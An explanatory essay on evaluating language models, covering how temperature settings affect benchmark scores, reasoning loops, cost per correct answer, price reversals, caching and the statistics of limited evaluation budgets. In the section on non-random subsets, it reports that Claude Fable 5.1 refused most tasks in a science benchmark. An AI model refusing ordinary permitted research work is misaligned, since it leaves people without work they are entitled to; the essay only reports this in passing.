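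A model that ignores the temperature setting, as DeepSeek's does in thinking mode, returns no error. Dai and Fan counted every model that returned an error, but only three that they knew ignored the setting, so their count of 33 is best read as a minimum.

Software between the evaluator and the model can also hide that the model rejects custom temperature settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores temperature on Opus 4.7, so a request that includes it still goes through. LiteLLM, which gives many companies' models a common interface, behaves differently. According to its documentation, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default.

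In one extreme case, Dai and Fan found a reseller serving the wrong model. It advertised Claude, GPT and Grok models, and they scanned eight of its Claude names. All eight gave nearly identical answers, with the same mistakes at the same lengths, although the real models have very different counting limits. The operator later confirmed that all the Claude names used a single Opus-class model inside a coding program. Dai and Fan also repeated one question eight times at zero temperature and got two different answers, which they took to mean that the temperature setting had no effect. This isn't conclusive, because their own results for Sonnet 4.6 show that a model's answers can also vary at zero temperature.

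A better check is to compare two temperatures. An evaluator could ask a model to name any city, repeating the request fifty times at temperature 0 and fifty times at temperature 1. If the answers are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect.

### How much temperature changes the average score

Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 made no statistically significant difference. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to reasoning models, which sample thousands of tokens before they answer.

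Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found much larger effects. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of math problems: 30 from the 2024 AIME, 40 from the AMC (another American contest), and 500 from the MATH500 collection. They capped output at 32,768 tokens.

They first measured how much scores changed when only the seed did. Across 20 runs, scores varied by up to 15 points on the AIME problems and 13 on the AMC problems. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but that can't be right for the largest ones. If a model solves question i with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of its score over repeated runs is

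√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

which is at most 9.1 points for 30 questions. The figures are more likely the distance between the best and worst runs. In the paper's later results, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model averaged 28.7% on the AIME problems with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. Average scores varied by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Changing top-p with the temperature fixed at 0.8 moved scores by up to 8 points, and higher values generally raised them.

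Some of the 15-point difference is noise. With ten runs at each temperature and a standard deviation of about 5 points per run, each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 11 such averages would typically differ by about 5 points even if temperature had no effect. The remaining difference is large enough to change a ranking. For these models, an evaluator who chose zero for consistency would often have lowered the open-weight scores and overstated the lead of a closed model with a fixed temperature.

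Hardware also affected scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Chance could again account for part of this, but equalising only the temperature would leave other differences of similar size.

The effect may be smaller in larger models. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok 4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems from AMO-Bench at four temperatures, with reasoning on and off, and with and without an instruction to work step by step. They collected one response per problem for each combination and checked all 624 responses by hand.

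| Temperature | Reasoning on, plain prompt | Reasoning on, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning off, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 7 of 78 |
| 0.4 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 6 of 78 |
| 0.7 | 23 of 39 | 20 of 39 | 7 of 78 |
| 1.0 | 20 of 39 | 23 of 39 | 3 of 78 |

With reasoning on, Grok solved between 42 and 44 of 78 problems at every temperature. Salah and Muneer see a pattern within these totals, with the plain prompt working best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt at the highest. But the difference is at most three problems out of 39, which is about one standard error (8 percentage points).

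They also report that reasoning helps more as the temperature rises, multiplying accuracy by 6 at zero and by 14.3 at 1.0. That increase comes almost entirely from the score without reasoning, which fell from seven correct answers to three. If temperature had no effect, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time.

The study gives no good evidence that temperature mattered, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. With reasoning on, the difference between temperatures of 0 and 1.0 was 1.3 points, with a margin of error of up to about 16 points. Salah and Muneer also reached Grok through OpenRouter, and the results would be just as flat if the temperature setting had been ignored. Checking the grades by hand had a clearer effect than temperature, raising overall accuracy from 22–24% to 29–32%.

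### Why a low temperature can trap a reasoning model

Reasoning models can do worse at low temperatures because they get stuck repeating themselves. Salah and Muneer note that DeepSeek recommended temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition.

A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, so repeated text tends to make further repetition more likely. Suppose a model keeps repeating the same 100-token argument. At the end of each pass, it chooses one of the three tokens from the earlier example, and the token with a score of 2 leads back to the start.

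| Temperature | Chance of leaving the loop after each pass | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 148 |
| 0 | 0 | No end |

At a temperature of 0.2, the loop would use about 14,800 tokens on average. At zero, it would continue until the response reached the output cap, and the model would usually get no credit. This calculation assumes the scores stay constant, but the model may become more likely to repeat itself with each pass, which would make the loop harder to leave at any temperature.

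Rerunning a truncated response with a higher token cap works if the model needed more room to finish, but a model stuck in a loop would only use up the extra tokens. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by reading the end of the response, and could rerun the looping ones at a higher temperature.

An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero wherever possible may cause such loops in open-weight models, while closed models with a fixed temperature run at their developers' chosen value. Davidson avoided this in the content moderation study by running the open-weight models at their recommended temperatures. How often current models loop at zero is less clear, because DeepSeek's advice is for a model from January 2025 and developers may have reduced the problem since.

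### Do unequal temperatures invalidate a comparison?

The case against comparing models at different temperatures rests on four premises:

1. The models ran at different temperatures.
2. Temperature affects the score of at least one of them.
3. The effect is large enough to matter for the gap between their scores.
4. The evaluator can't separate this effect from the difference between the models.

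If all four are true, temperature is a confound and the gap doesn't show which model is better.

A closed model with no temperature control still runs at some temperature, and evaluators often can't tell whether it differs from the one they chose for the open-weight model. Setting the temperature to 1 wherever possible is one attempt to make a match more likely.

Whether temperature affects the score depends on the model and the test. The small open-weight models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study were sensitive to it, while Grok 4.1 showed no clear change. If temperature changes one model's score by a few points more than another's, it could reverse a 2-point lead but not a 30-point one.

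The claim that evaluators can't separate the effect of temperature is usually the weakest, because they can vary the temperature of the open-weight model. Suppose a closed model scores 75% at an unknown temperature, and the open-weight model scores between 62% and 70% when run at several temperatures from 0 to 1. The closed model then leads by 5 to 13 points, whichever of those temperatures the closed model used. If the open-weight model had scored between 62% and 78%, the gap could be anything from a 13-point lead for the closed model to a 3-point lead for the open one, so temperature could decide the ranking. The evaluator would also have to allow for random noise and for the possibility that the closed model's temperature was above 1.

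The argument also depends on equal temperatures making the comparison fair, but the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models, because the formula divides scores whose scale depends on training. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives the three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0 picks the first token 87% of the time, while a model that gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 picks it 67% of the time. The first model would need a temperature of 2 to match the second model's sampling at 1.

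Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model and keeping it the same across tasks. By this standard, a fair comparison will often use different temperatures for different models. This works for comparing models at their best, but an evaluator can tune only the models that accept a temperature. A closed model's developer may have chosen its fixed temperature to do well on in-house tests, to lower costs or for some other reason.

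Tuning the temperature on the test questions would also inflate the open-weight model's score, as it would with effort levels. With a standard error of 1.5 points at each of 11 temperatures, the best score would be about 2.4 points too high on average, even if temperature made no difference.

### Spread and repeated attempts

Temperature can change how much scores vary between runs without changing their average. Perfectly greedy decoding would give the same score every time, but that score wouldn't necessarily measure ability precisely. If a model solves a problem in 60% of sampled runs, then with greedy decoding the model would either solve that problem every time or fail it every time. On a test with 30 problems, a few problems like this could move the score by several points, and repeating the run would not reveal the error.

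Models without temperature control can still give stable averages. Dai and Fan measured nine such models repeatedly. The models often gave different answers to the same question, but their estimated counting limits had standard deviations of only 0.7% to 6%. Measurements that started from shorter lists varied more, and a single measurement could differ from the others by 20 to 30%. Averaging over many questions or runs therefore provides much of the stability evaluators hoped to get from a temperature of zero, as long as they can afford the runs.

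The setting matters most when an evaluator gives a model several attempts. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Under perfectly greedy decoding, every attempt is the same, so extra attempts add nothing. Suppose a model at zero temperature solves the same half of the questions on every attempt. At a temperature of 1, it has a 0.9 probability of solving each question in 40% of the set and a 0.2 probability of solving each of the others.

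| Measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 48% |
| Right answer in more than half of 11 attempts | 50% | 41% |
| Right answer in at least one of 11 attempts | 50% | 95% |

With one attempt, the two settings score almost the same. When one success in 11 attempts is enough, the higher temperature scores 45 points more. Zero temperature does better under a majority vote in this example, because the model usually gets the harder questions wrong. If its wrong answers were all different, accepting the most common answer could score higher than 41%.

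These numbers are invented, but real comparisons also change with the number of attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared several models with the ones they were trained from, using the 2024 AIME problems. When the number of attempts rose from one to ten, DeepScaleR's lead over its base model fell from 9.0 points to 0.2, while S1.1-7B's lead over its base model grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. The researchers don't attribute either change to temperature, but both show that a gap measured on single attempts can't replace one measured on the best of ten.

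If an evaluator runs an open-weight model at temperature zero and a closed model at its fixed temperature, the comparison could be fair for single attempts but misleading for repeated ones. The closed model would probably produce varied answers, while the open-weight model would give nearly the same answer each time. The evaluator can correct this by raising the open-weight model's temperature for the repeated attempts. If the closed model is the one that varies too little, only its developer can raise its temperature.

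## From the price of a token to the cost of a solved task

Averaging over repeated runs gives steadier scores, but the evaluator has to pay for every run. List prices are a poor guide to the bill, because one model may use ten times as many tokens as another on the same question. A low bill is also poor value if most of the answers are wrong.

### Cost per correct answer

The realised cost of one response is

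C = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

where the output tokens include reasoning. The cost per correct answer, which is the total for all attempts divided by the number of correct answers, equals the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 10 cents per correct answer.

The cost of a solved task should include failed attempts, because the evaluator pays for them too. They can cost more than successful ones, since a model that is stuck may keep reasoning until it reaches the output cap.

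| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 40 |
| Cost of a successful attempt | 5 cents | 4 cents |
| Cost of a failed attempt | 5 cents | 12 cents |
| Total cost | $5.00 | $8.80 |
| Cost per correct answer | 6.25 cents | 22 cents |

When failed attempts are included, each correct answer from B costs 3.5 times as much as one from A. An evaluator who looked only at successful attempts would conclude that B was 20% cheaper.

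On difficult tasks, the cost per success can be much higher than the cost per attempt. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 11 cents per round but 64 cents per solved task. Even so, some studies report costs for successful runs only. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gave five models the same software task and compared costs over the runs that completed it. In one run, a model repeated itself across 108 tool calls and cost about ten times as much as in a typical run. An average over completed runs would exclude a run like that if it failed.

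Moon kept every paid call in the total, including wrong and unanswered ones. These are the results for three closed models on the AIME 2026 problems, with no effort level stated:

| Model | Correct answers | Mean cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

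One $1.99 call made up 31% of Fable's total cost. Without that call, Fable's average would have been 15.5 cents.

Cost per correct answer treats a wrong answer as wasted tokens and nothing more, although a mistake can be far more expensive than that. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) therefore puts a price on each error. If an attempt costs c, the success rate is a and an error costs λ, the expected cost per question is

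c + λ(1 − a)

In Moon's results, Fable cost 19.3 cents more per call than Terra and made 6.7 fewer mistakes per 100 questions. Fable would be cheaper overall if a mistake cost more than about $2.89, even though its cost per correct answer was almost nine times Terra's. However, the difference in accuracy is only two answers and could be due to chance. On difficult problems from the MATH collection, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* found that reasoning models offered better value than other models once a mistake cost more than 20 cents.

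### When the model with the lower price costs more

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which exists in two versions, measures how often list prices put models in the wrong order. It adds each model's input and output prices per million tokens to get a single list price, then compares every pair of models on every task.

| Version | Tasks | Comparisons | Cases where the model with the lower list price cost more |
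|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 9 | 252 | 21.8% |
| May 2026 | 12 | 336 | 32% |

Both versions tested eight models, which makes 28 pairs per task. The revised version added agent tasks and included at least one different model, so the higher percentage doesn't mean reversals became more common over time. In the revised version, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash cost 38% more than GPT-5.4 across all tasks, although its list price was 80% lower.

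In one example from the first version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a competition problem about the odds of winning a lottery, using similar methods.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Total output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Price per million output tokens (February 2026) | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of output | 1.43 cents | 3.70 cents |

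GPT-5.2's price per output token was 4.7 times Gemini's, but Gemini used 12 times as many tokens, so Gemini's response cost about 2.6 times as much. If reasoning tokens had been free, GPT-5.2's output would have cost 0.79 cents and Gemini's 0.18 cents, roughly the same ratio as their list prices.

Chen and colleagues applied the same test to the whole first version by recalculating every cost with reasoning tokens priced at zero. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.563 to 0.873. The two results are equivalent, because with 28 pairs and no ties, τ equals 1 − 2 × (reversals ÷ 28). The change was largest on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, where reversals fell from 9 to 2 and reasoning made up as much as 97.9% of a model's output.

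The calculation shows which tokens account for the reversals, but not what the models would cost with reasoning switched off, because their answers might then be longer.

Some of the reversals come from the settings. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off and the other seven models with it on. According to their cost figures, 25 of the 55 reversals in the first version involve Haiku. Without it, 30 of 189 comparisons are reversals, or 15.9%. Haiku is also part of the most extreme case, on MMLU-Pro, where Gemini 3 Flash had the lower list price but cost 28 times as much to run ($219 against $7.84). Among the models that reasoned, the largest reversal was on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 there and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41, a ratio of nine, although Gemini's list price was less than half of Opus's.

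The cost ranking also changes with the task, so a ranking from one benchmark may be wrong for another. Opus 4.6 cost about 50% more than GPT-5.2 on the AIME problems but 40% less on SimpleQA. None of these figures takes accuracy into account, so a model that cost more than expected may also have given more correct answers.

On agent tasks, cost also depends on the number of turns. For the revised version, Chen and colleagues divided cost differences among their causes using Shapley values, which average the effect of changing each factor over every order in which the factors could change. The main causes were reasoning tokens and turns, and one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same query. *TurnCost* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. Between its cheapest and most expensive runs, the median number of turns rose from 36 to 168 and the median cost rose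 sevenfold, although the tool results in each turn became shorter. *TurnCost* notes that some link between turns and cost is inevitable because the cost is a sum over turns.

### How much the cost varies between runs

The same model can cost very different amounts each time it answers the same question. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 AIME questions to three models six times and compared how many reasoning tokens the runs used.

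| Model | Average standard deviation, as a share of the mean | Largest ratio between longest and shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38% | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 2.0 |

Much of this variation averages out over a benchmark. If 60 questions cost about the same and their costs vary independently, a standard deviation of 38% per question becomes 38% ÷ √60, or about 5%, for the total. The total varies more if a few questions account for most of the cost, as in Moon's test of Fable.

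Predicting the cost of a new question is harder. Chen and colleagues found that predicting it from the length of the prompt was hardly better than always guessing the model's average cost. Using the cost of similar questions reduced the average error by 23%. An evaluator estimating the cost of a benchmark is therefore better off running a sample of it than working from list prices.

### Do open-weight models use more tokens?

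In August 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* provided some evidence that open-weight models used more tokens than closed ones, generally 1.5 to 4 times as many. Because several closed models returned only a summary of their reasoning, the study relied mainly on the number of output tokens each company charged for.

The gap in token use was widest on five trivial questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens as the most token-efficient closed models, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. The gap was smaller on six math problems and smaller still on a few logic puzzles. With so few questions, the ratios are rough. The study also left out problems that might take more than 30,000 tokens, so it can't show how the models compare on very long reasoning.

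Two open-weight models did not fit the pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was among the most token-efficient models in the study, and NVIDIA's Nemotron used fewer tokens on the math problems than most closed models. On one AIME problem, gpt-oss-120b averaged 268 reasoning tokens, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104. The difference more likely came from training than from whether the weights were public, since Nous Research found that closed models were using fewer tokens with each version while DeepSeek's and Qwen's were using more.

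The 2026 measurements don't show a consistent gap between open and closed models. In the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 used 91.6 million reasoning tokens across all nine tasks. That was 2.7 times as many as GPT-5.2 (34.1 million), about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (91.9 million) and less than half as many as Gemini 3 Flash (208.7 million). Both Gemini models are closed, but their token counts were nearer to Kimi's than to GPT-5.2's.

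Price reversals in that study rarely worked against open-weight models either. Leaving out Haiku, there were 90 comparisons between a closed model and either Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax-M2.5. The open-weight model had the lower list price but the higher cost in only one of them, on MMLU-Pro, where Kimi cost $44 and GPT-5.2 cost $35. In seven other cases, the closed Gemini 3 Flash cost more than Kimi despite a list price ten cents lower.

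Which model looks more efficient can also depend on which tokens the evaluator counts. In *CLASHarness*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro used 2.7 times as many output tokens per round as GPT-5.6 Luna, but less than a fifth as many input tokens. DeepSeek cost 27 cents per solved task, compared with Luna's 64 cents. DeepSeek ran at high effort and Luna at medium, which may explain some of the difference in output tokens.

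Token counts are not informative if a cap has determined them. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists average token counts for five closed and four open-weight models. On the AIME problems, two of the open-weight models, from Alibaba and Moonshot AI, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and solved nothing. A 2,048-token cap probably truncated nearly every response.

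### Cost per task in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, began publishing a cost per task in June. It divides the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, by the number of tasks. The total includes the cost of failed attempts, but the result is a cost per task attempted, not per correct answer. The company added Kimi K3 to the comparison in July.

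| Model | Weights | Cost per task | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $0.99 | June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 | July 2026 |

Kimi K3 cost over 20 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro and only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek scored 44 on the index in June, below the leading closed models, GPT-5.5 (55) and Opus 4.8 (56).

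These costs combine token use with price, and the two can move in opposite directions. Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens on the index than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but Moonshot AI raised the output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens, so the cost of output roughly tripled. The change in token use also depends on the task. On a separate test of long office-style projects, Artificial Analysis found that K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task, up from 42,000 for K2.6, and took 83 turns instead of 54.

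In other comparisons, token price explains almost all of the difference in cost. Four of the five models in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* used between 74,755 and 83,600 tokens in a median completed run, but the cost ranged from 0.85 to 9.22 cents. Two of the five models ran on local machines, and the study priced them at the cost of renting similar hardware. The study covered only one software task, but it shows that list prices can predict costs well when models use similar numbers of tokens.

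The June and July figures are already out of date. Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index on October 27, 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a largely new set of nine evaluations, so the new costs per task aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Costs have also continued to change. On November 18, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon, which had taken first place on the new index three weeks earlier.

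### What a list price measures

A list price depends partly on the cost of computation, but also on the company's profit margin, its competitors' prices and any discounts it offers. The realised cost therefore reflects the market at a particular time and doesn't measure how much computation a model needs.

Companies rarely publish what it costs to run their models, but open-weight models give some idea of how far price and cost can diverge. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) ran several of them on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors. Gemma 4 31B cost 19 cents per million tokens to run, and Qwen3.6-27B cost 18 cents. The cloud prices in late May 2026 were 37 cents for Gemma and $3.60 for Qwen. Qwen's price was about ten times Gemma's, although the two models needed about the same amount of hardware time per token.

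Competition can also change prices much faster than hardware improves. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, and attributes the drop to DeepSeek-R1. Some of the drop probably reflects a different mix of models, since a cheap new model lowers the average even if no other company cuts its price.

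Customers also pay different prices for the same model. According to DoiT, a cloud services company, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens in August 2026. It charged $15 for batch requests, which can take up to 24 hours, and about 2.5 times the standard rate for priority service. The same response could therefore cost about five times as much with priority service as in a batch. OpenAI also doubled the input price and raised the output price by half for the whole session if a request exceeded about 272,000 input tokens, which could make long agent tasks more expensive.

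Promotions change costs without any change in the model. Running one model at high effort in *CLASHarness* cost $2,165 at its regular price and $1,725 at a reduced price due to last until at least November 2026. The reduction lowered the cost per solved task from about $14.73 to $11.73.

### Caching

Caching makes agent tasks much cheaper, because the provider stores the results of processing the conversation and charges less when the next call resends it. GPT-6 Astra's list price was $10 per million input tokens, or $1 per million for cached ones. In CLASHarness, 62.2% of its input tokens came from the cache, so the average input price was about $4.40 per million.

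The discount for cached input can make a model with a lower list price more expensive to use. *TurnCost* found that switching partway through a task to a weaker model, at 20% of the stronger model's list price, lost money once caching was taken into account. Suppose the conversation is 100,000 tokens long and the stronger model costs $5 per million input tokens, or 50 cents per million if they are cached. Rereading the conversation with the stronger model costs 5 cents. The weaker model costs $1 per million, but it has none of the conversation cached, so reading the same text costs 10 cents.

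Evaluators differ in how they treat caching. The first version of Chen and colleagues' study did not use it, while Artificial Analysis has included its effect on cost since June 2026. An agent's cost could therefore differ greatly between two evaluations with the same list prices and token counts.

### The many prices of an open-weight model

Each host of an open-weight model sets its own price, and a single host may have several. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists output at $15 per million tokens for immediate responses, $11.25 for delayed ones and $7.50 for overnight processing. The highest matches Moonshot AI's own price. A report that gives "the price of Kimi K3" without naming the host and service tier could be off by a factor of two.

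Open-weight models also vary greatly in price. In August 2026, Willison gave the output price of DeepSeek V4 Flash as 27 cents per million tokens, about 1/55 of Kimi K3's.

An evaluator who runs the model in-house pays for hardware instead of tokens. The cost per token is the server's cost per second divided by the tokens it produces per second. Wani and colleagues estimated that their server would cost $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or $0.00633 per second. Qwen3.5-397B produced 44,400 tokens per second across many simultaneous requests, so a million tokens cost 14 cents. The cloud price was $3.60 per million, about 25 times as much. For the six models they tested, the cloud cost between 2 and 26 times as much as their own server.

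Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and their estimate assumes the server is always busy. An idle server costs nearly as much as a busy one, so using it half the time almost doubles the cost per token. At their prices, Qwen3.5-397B would be cheaper to run in-house if the server were busy more than about 4% of the time, but Gemma 4 31B only if it were busy more than half the time. An evaluator who bought such a server to run one short benchmark a month would pay more per token than the cloud price for either model.

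## How price limits what an evaluator runs

An evaluator with a fixed sum of money often gives an expensive model fewer runs, fewer tasks, a lower effort setting or a smaller token budget, or leaves it out altogether. Some of these savings only make the model's score less certain, but others change its expected score, so a high price can make a model look worse than it is.

Testing agents can cost enough to limit how many runs an evaluator makes. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in API fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), and a single run of one of them, GAIA, has cost as much as $2,829. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares models on nine agent benchmarks, relied mostly on single runs because repeats were too expensive. *AutoformBench* (2026), which asks models to put advanced mathematics into a form that a computer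 can check, ran nine models once on each of 341 tasks. This cost $125,606, of which 61.8% was spent on failed runs.

| Saving | Expected score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer runs per task, with the results averaged | No change | Wider |
| A random subset of the tasks | No change | Wider |
| Only the first or the cheapest tasks | Can rise or fall | Wider |
| Lower effort or a smaller token budget | Usually falls | Little change |
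| Fewer attempts when one success is enough | Falls | Depends on the task |
| A cheaper host for an open-weight model | May fall | Little change |

### Fewer runs and fewer tasks

Tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If an evaluator draws n tasks at random and runs each one k times, the standard error of the average score is

standard error = √((between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / n)

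Miller (2024) derives this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The between-task variance is how much the model's success rate differs across tasks, and the within-task variance is how much its result changes between runs of the same task.

Suppose these variances are 0.11 and 0.10. Their sum, 0.21, fits a model that scores 70%, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose also that the cheap model costs $0.10 per run and the expensive one $3.20, a ratio of 32. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 costs about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro in Artificial Analysis's July figures.

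| Model | Tasks | Runs per task | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 200 | 8 | $160 | 2.5 points |
| Expensive | 50 | 1 | $160 | 6.5 points |
| Expensive | 50 | 4 | $640 | 5.2 points |
| Expensive | 200 | 1 | $640 | 3.2 points |
| Expensive | 200 | 8 | $5,120 | 2.5 points |

If the evaluator spends $160 on each model, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.5² + 6.5²), or about 6.9 points. By the usual 95% standard, an observed gap of less than about 13.6 points could be due to chance. The true gap would have to be about 19 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

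Extra runs of the cheap model hardly help, because nearly all of the error comes from the expensive one. Even with unlimited runs on its 200 tasks, the error in the gap would still be about 6.9 points. With the same $320, the evaluator would do better to run the cheap model once per task, for $20, and spend the remaining $300 running the expensive model on 93 tasks. The error in the gap would then fall to 5.8 points.

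Running new tasks also reduces error more than repeating old ones. For $640, the expensive model can attempt 50 tasks four times or 200 tasks once, and the 200 tasks give a smaller error. Even unlimited repeats of the same 50 tasks would leave an error of 4.7 points. Repeats help even less on a large test. With AutoformBench's 341 tasks and the variances above, a second run would reduce each model's error from 2.5 to 2.2 points and cost roughly another $125,000 across the nine models.

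These figures are correct only if the two scores are independent. When both models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends analysing the difference task by task, because this cancels out some of the variation in difficulty. If the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across 200 shared tasks, with eight runs of the cheap model and one of the expensive model, the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection falls from 11.4 points to 9.3.

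Repeated runs matter more in paired comparisons. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analysed many pairs of models and found that, after pairing, results usually varied more between runs than between tasks. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant with single runs and no pairing. Pairing the results and averaging over runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points. But averaging requires running both models repeatedly, including the expensive one.

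Single runs on small tests can leave even large gaps unresolved. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an error of about 9 points for the gap between single runs of two models on 50 tasks. The paper also listed the runs on seven benchmarks that offered the best accuracy for their cost. Of the 35 steps from one such run to the next more expensive one, 27 gave accuracy gains too small to distinguish from chance.

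### Subsets that are not random

Running fewer tasks leaves the expected score unchanged only if the evaluator chooses the tasks at random. Taking the first few is quicker but can mislead. To choose an output cap for the GPQA Diamond science questions, Bahuguna (2026, *When Self-Consistency Backfires*) first ran a model on the eight questions with the lowest identification numbers, and every response finished within 6,144 tokens. In the full run, 29% of responses hit the 6,144-token cap, because responses to the other questions were 1.7 times as long on average.

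Bahuguna estimated that a large enough cap would be about 41,000 tokens and that a run with that cap would cost $4.19. Only $1.16 of the budget remained, so Bahuguna left the planned comparison unevaluated instead of scoring only the responses that finished.

If two models have attempted different tasks, an evaluator can partly correct for the difference. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) asks agents to rank experiments by their results, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Fable 5.1 had scores on only 30 of the 100 public tasks, mainly because it refused most of the others. The study estimated how each model would have done on all 100 by assuming that each score was the sum of a task effect and a model effect. This lowered Fable's average from 0.453 to 0.421 and its rank from second to fourth.

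The same correction would work if an evaluator had skipped some of a model's tasks because of price. The correction assumes that a hard task lowers every model's score by the same amount, and it can't recover the precision lost to missing scores. Fable's interval ran from 0.326 to 0.508, while the interval for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, which had scores on all 100 tasks, ran from 0.373 to 0.486.

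### Lower effort, fewer attempts and limits in dollars

An evaluator who lowers a model's reasoning effort to save money may also lower its score, and repeating the test won't correct this. The size of the drop depends on the test. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.8 points higher at high effort than at medium on OSWorld2. On the easier OSWorld, medium effort came within 2 points of extra-high effort and cost 15% less.

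When only a model's best attempt counts, running fewer attempts tends to lower its score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave every model three attempts at each AI research task and kept the best result. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at about $90 per attempt, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 at $33. Giving Opus only one attempt would have saved about $180 per task, but could easily have put it behind GLM-5.2. If the study had reported the average of the attempts instead, running only one would have made Opus's score less certain but not systematically lower.

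Some evaluators set the limit in dollars. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Under such a rule, a model at half the price gets about twice as many tokens, so a price cut could raise a model's score even if the model hadn't changed.

A mistake in that study shows how price affects the result. The software used too low a price for GPT-6 Astra, whose real costs were 1.8 to 2.0 times the recorded ones, so Astra could spend nearly $600 per conjecture instead of $300. The researchers recalculated the costs and removed from Astra's results a conjecture it had disproved for $405. That left Astra with two solutions, while the other four models had none. Recalculating could not correct the budget display Astra had worked with, which still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300.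 Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

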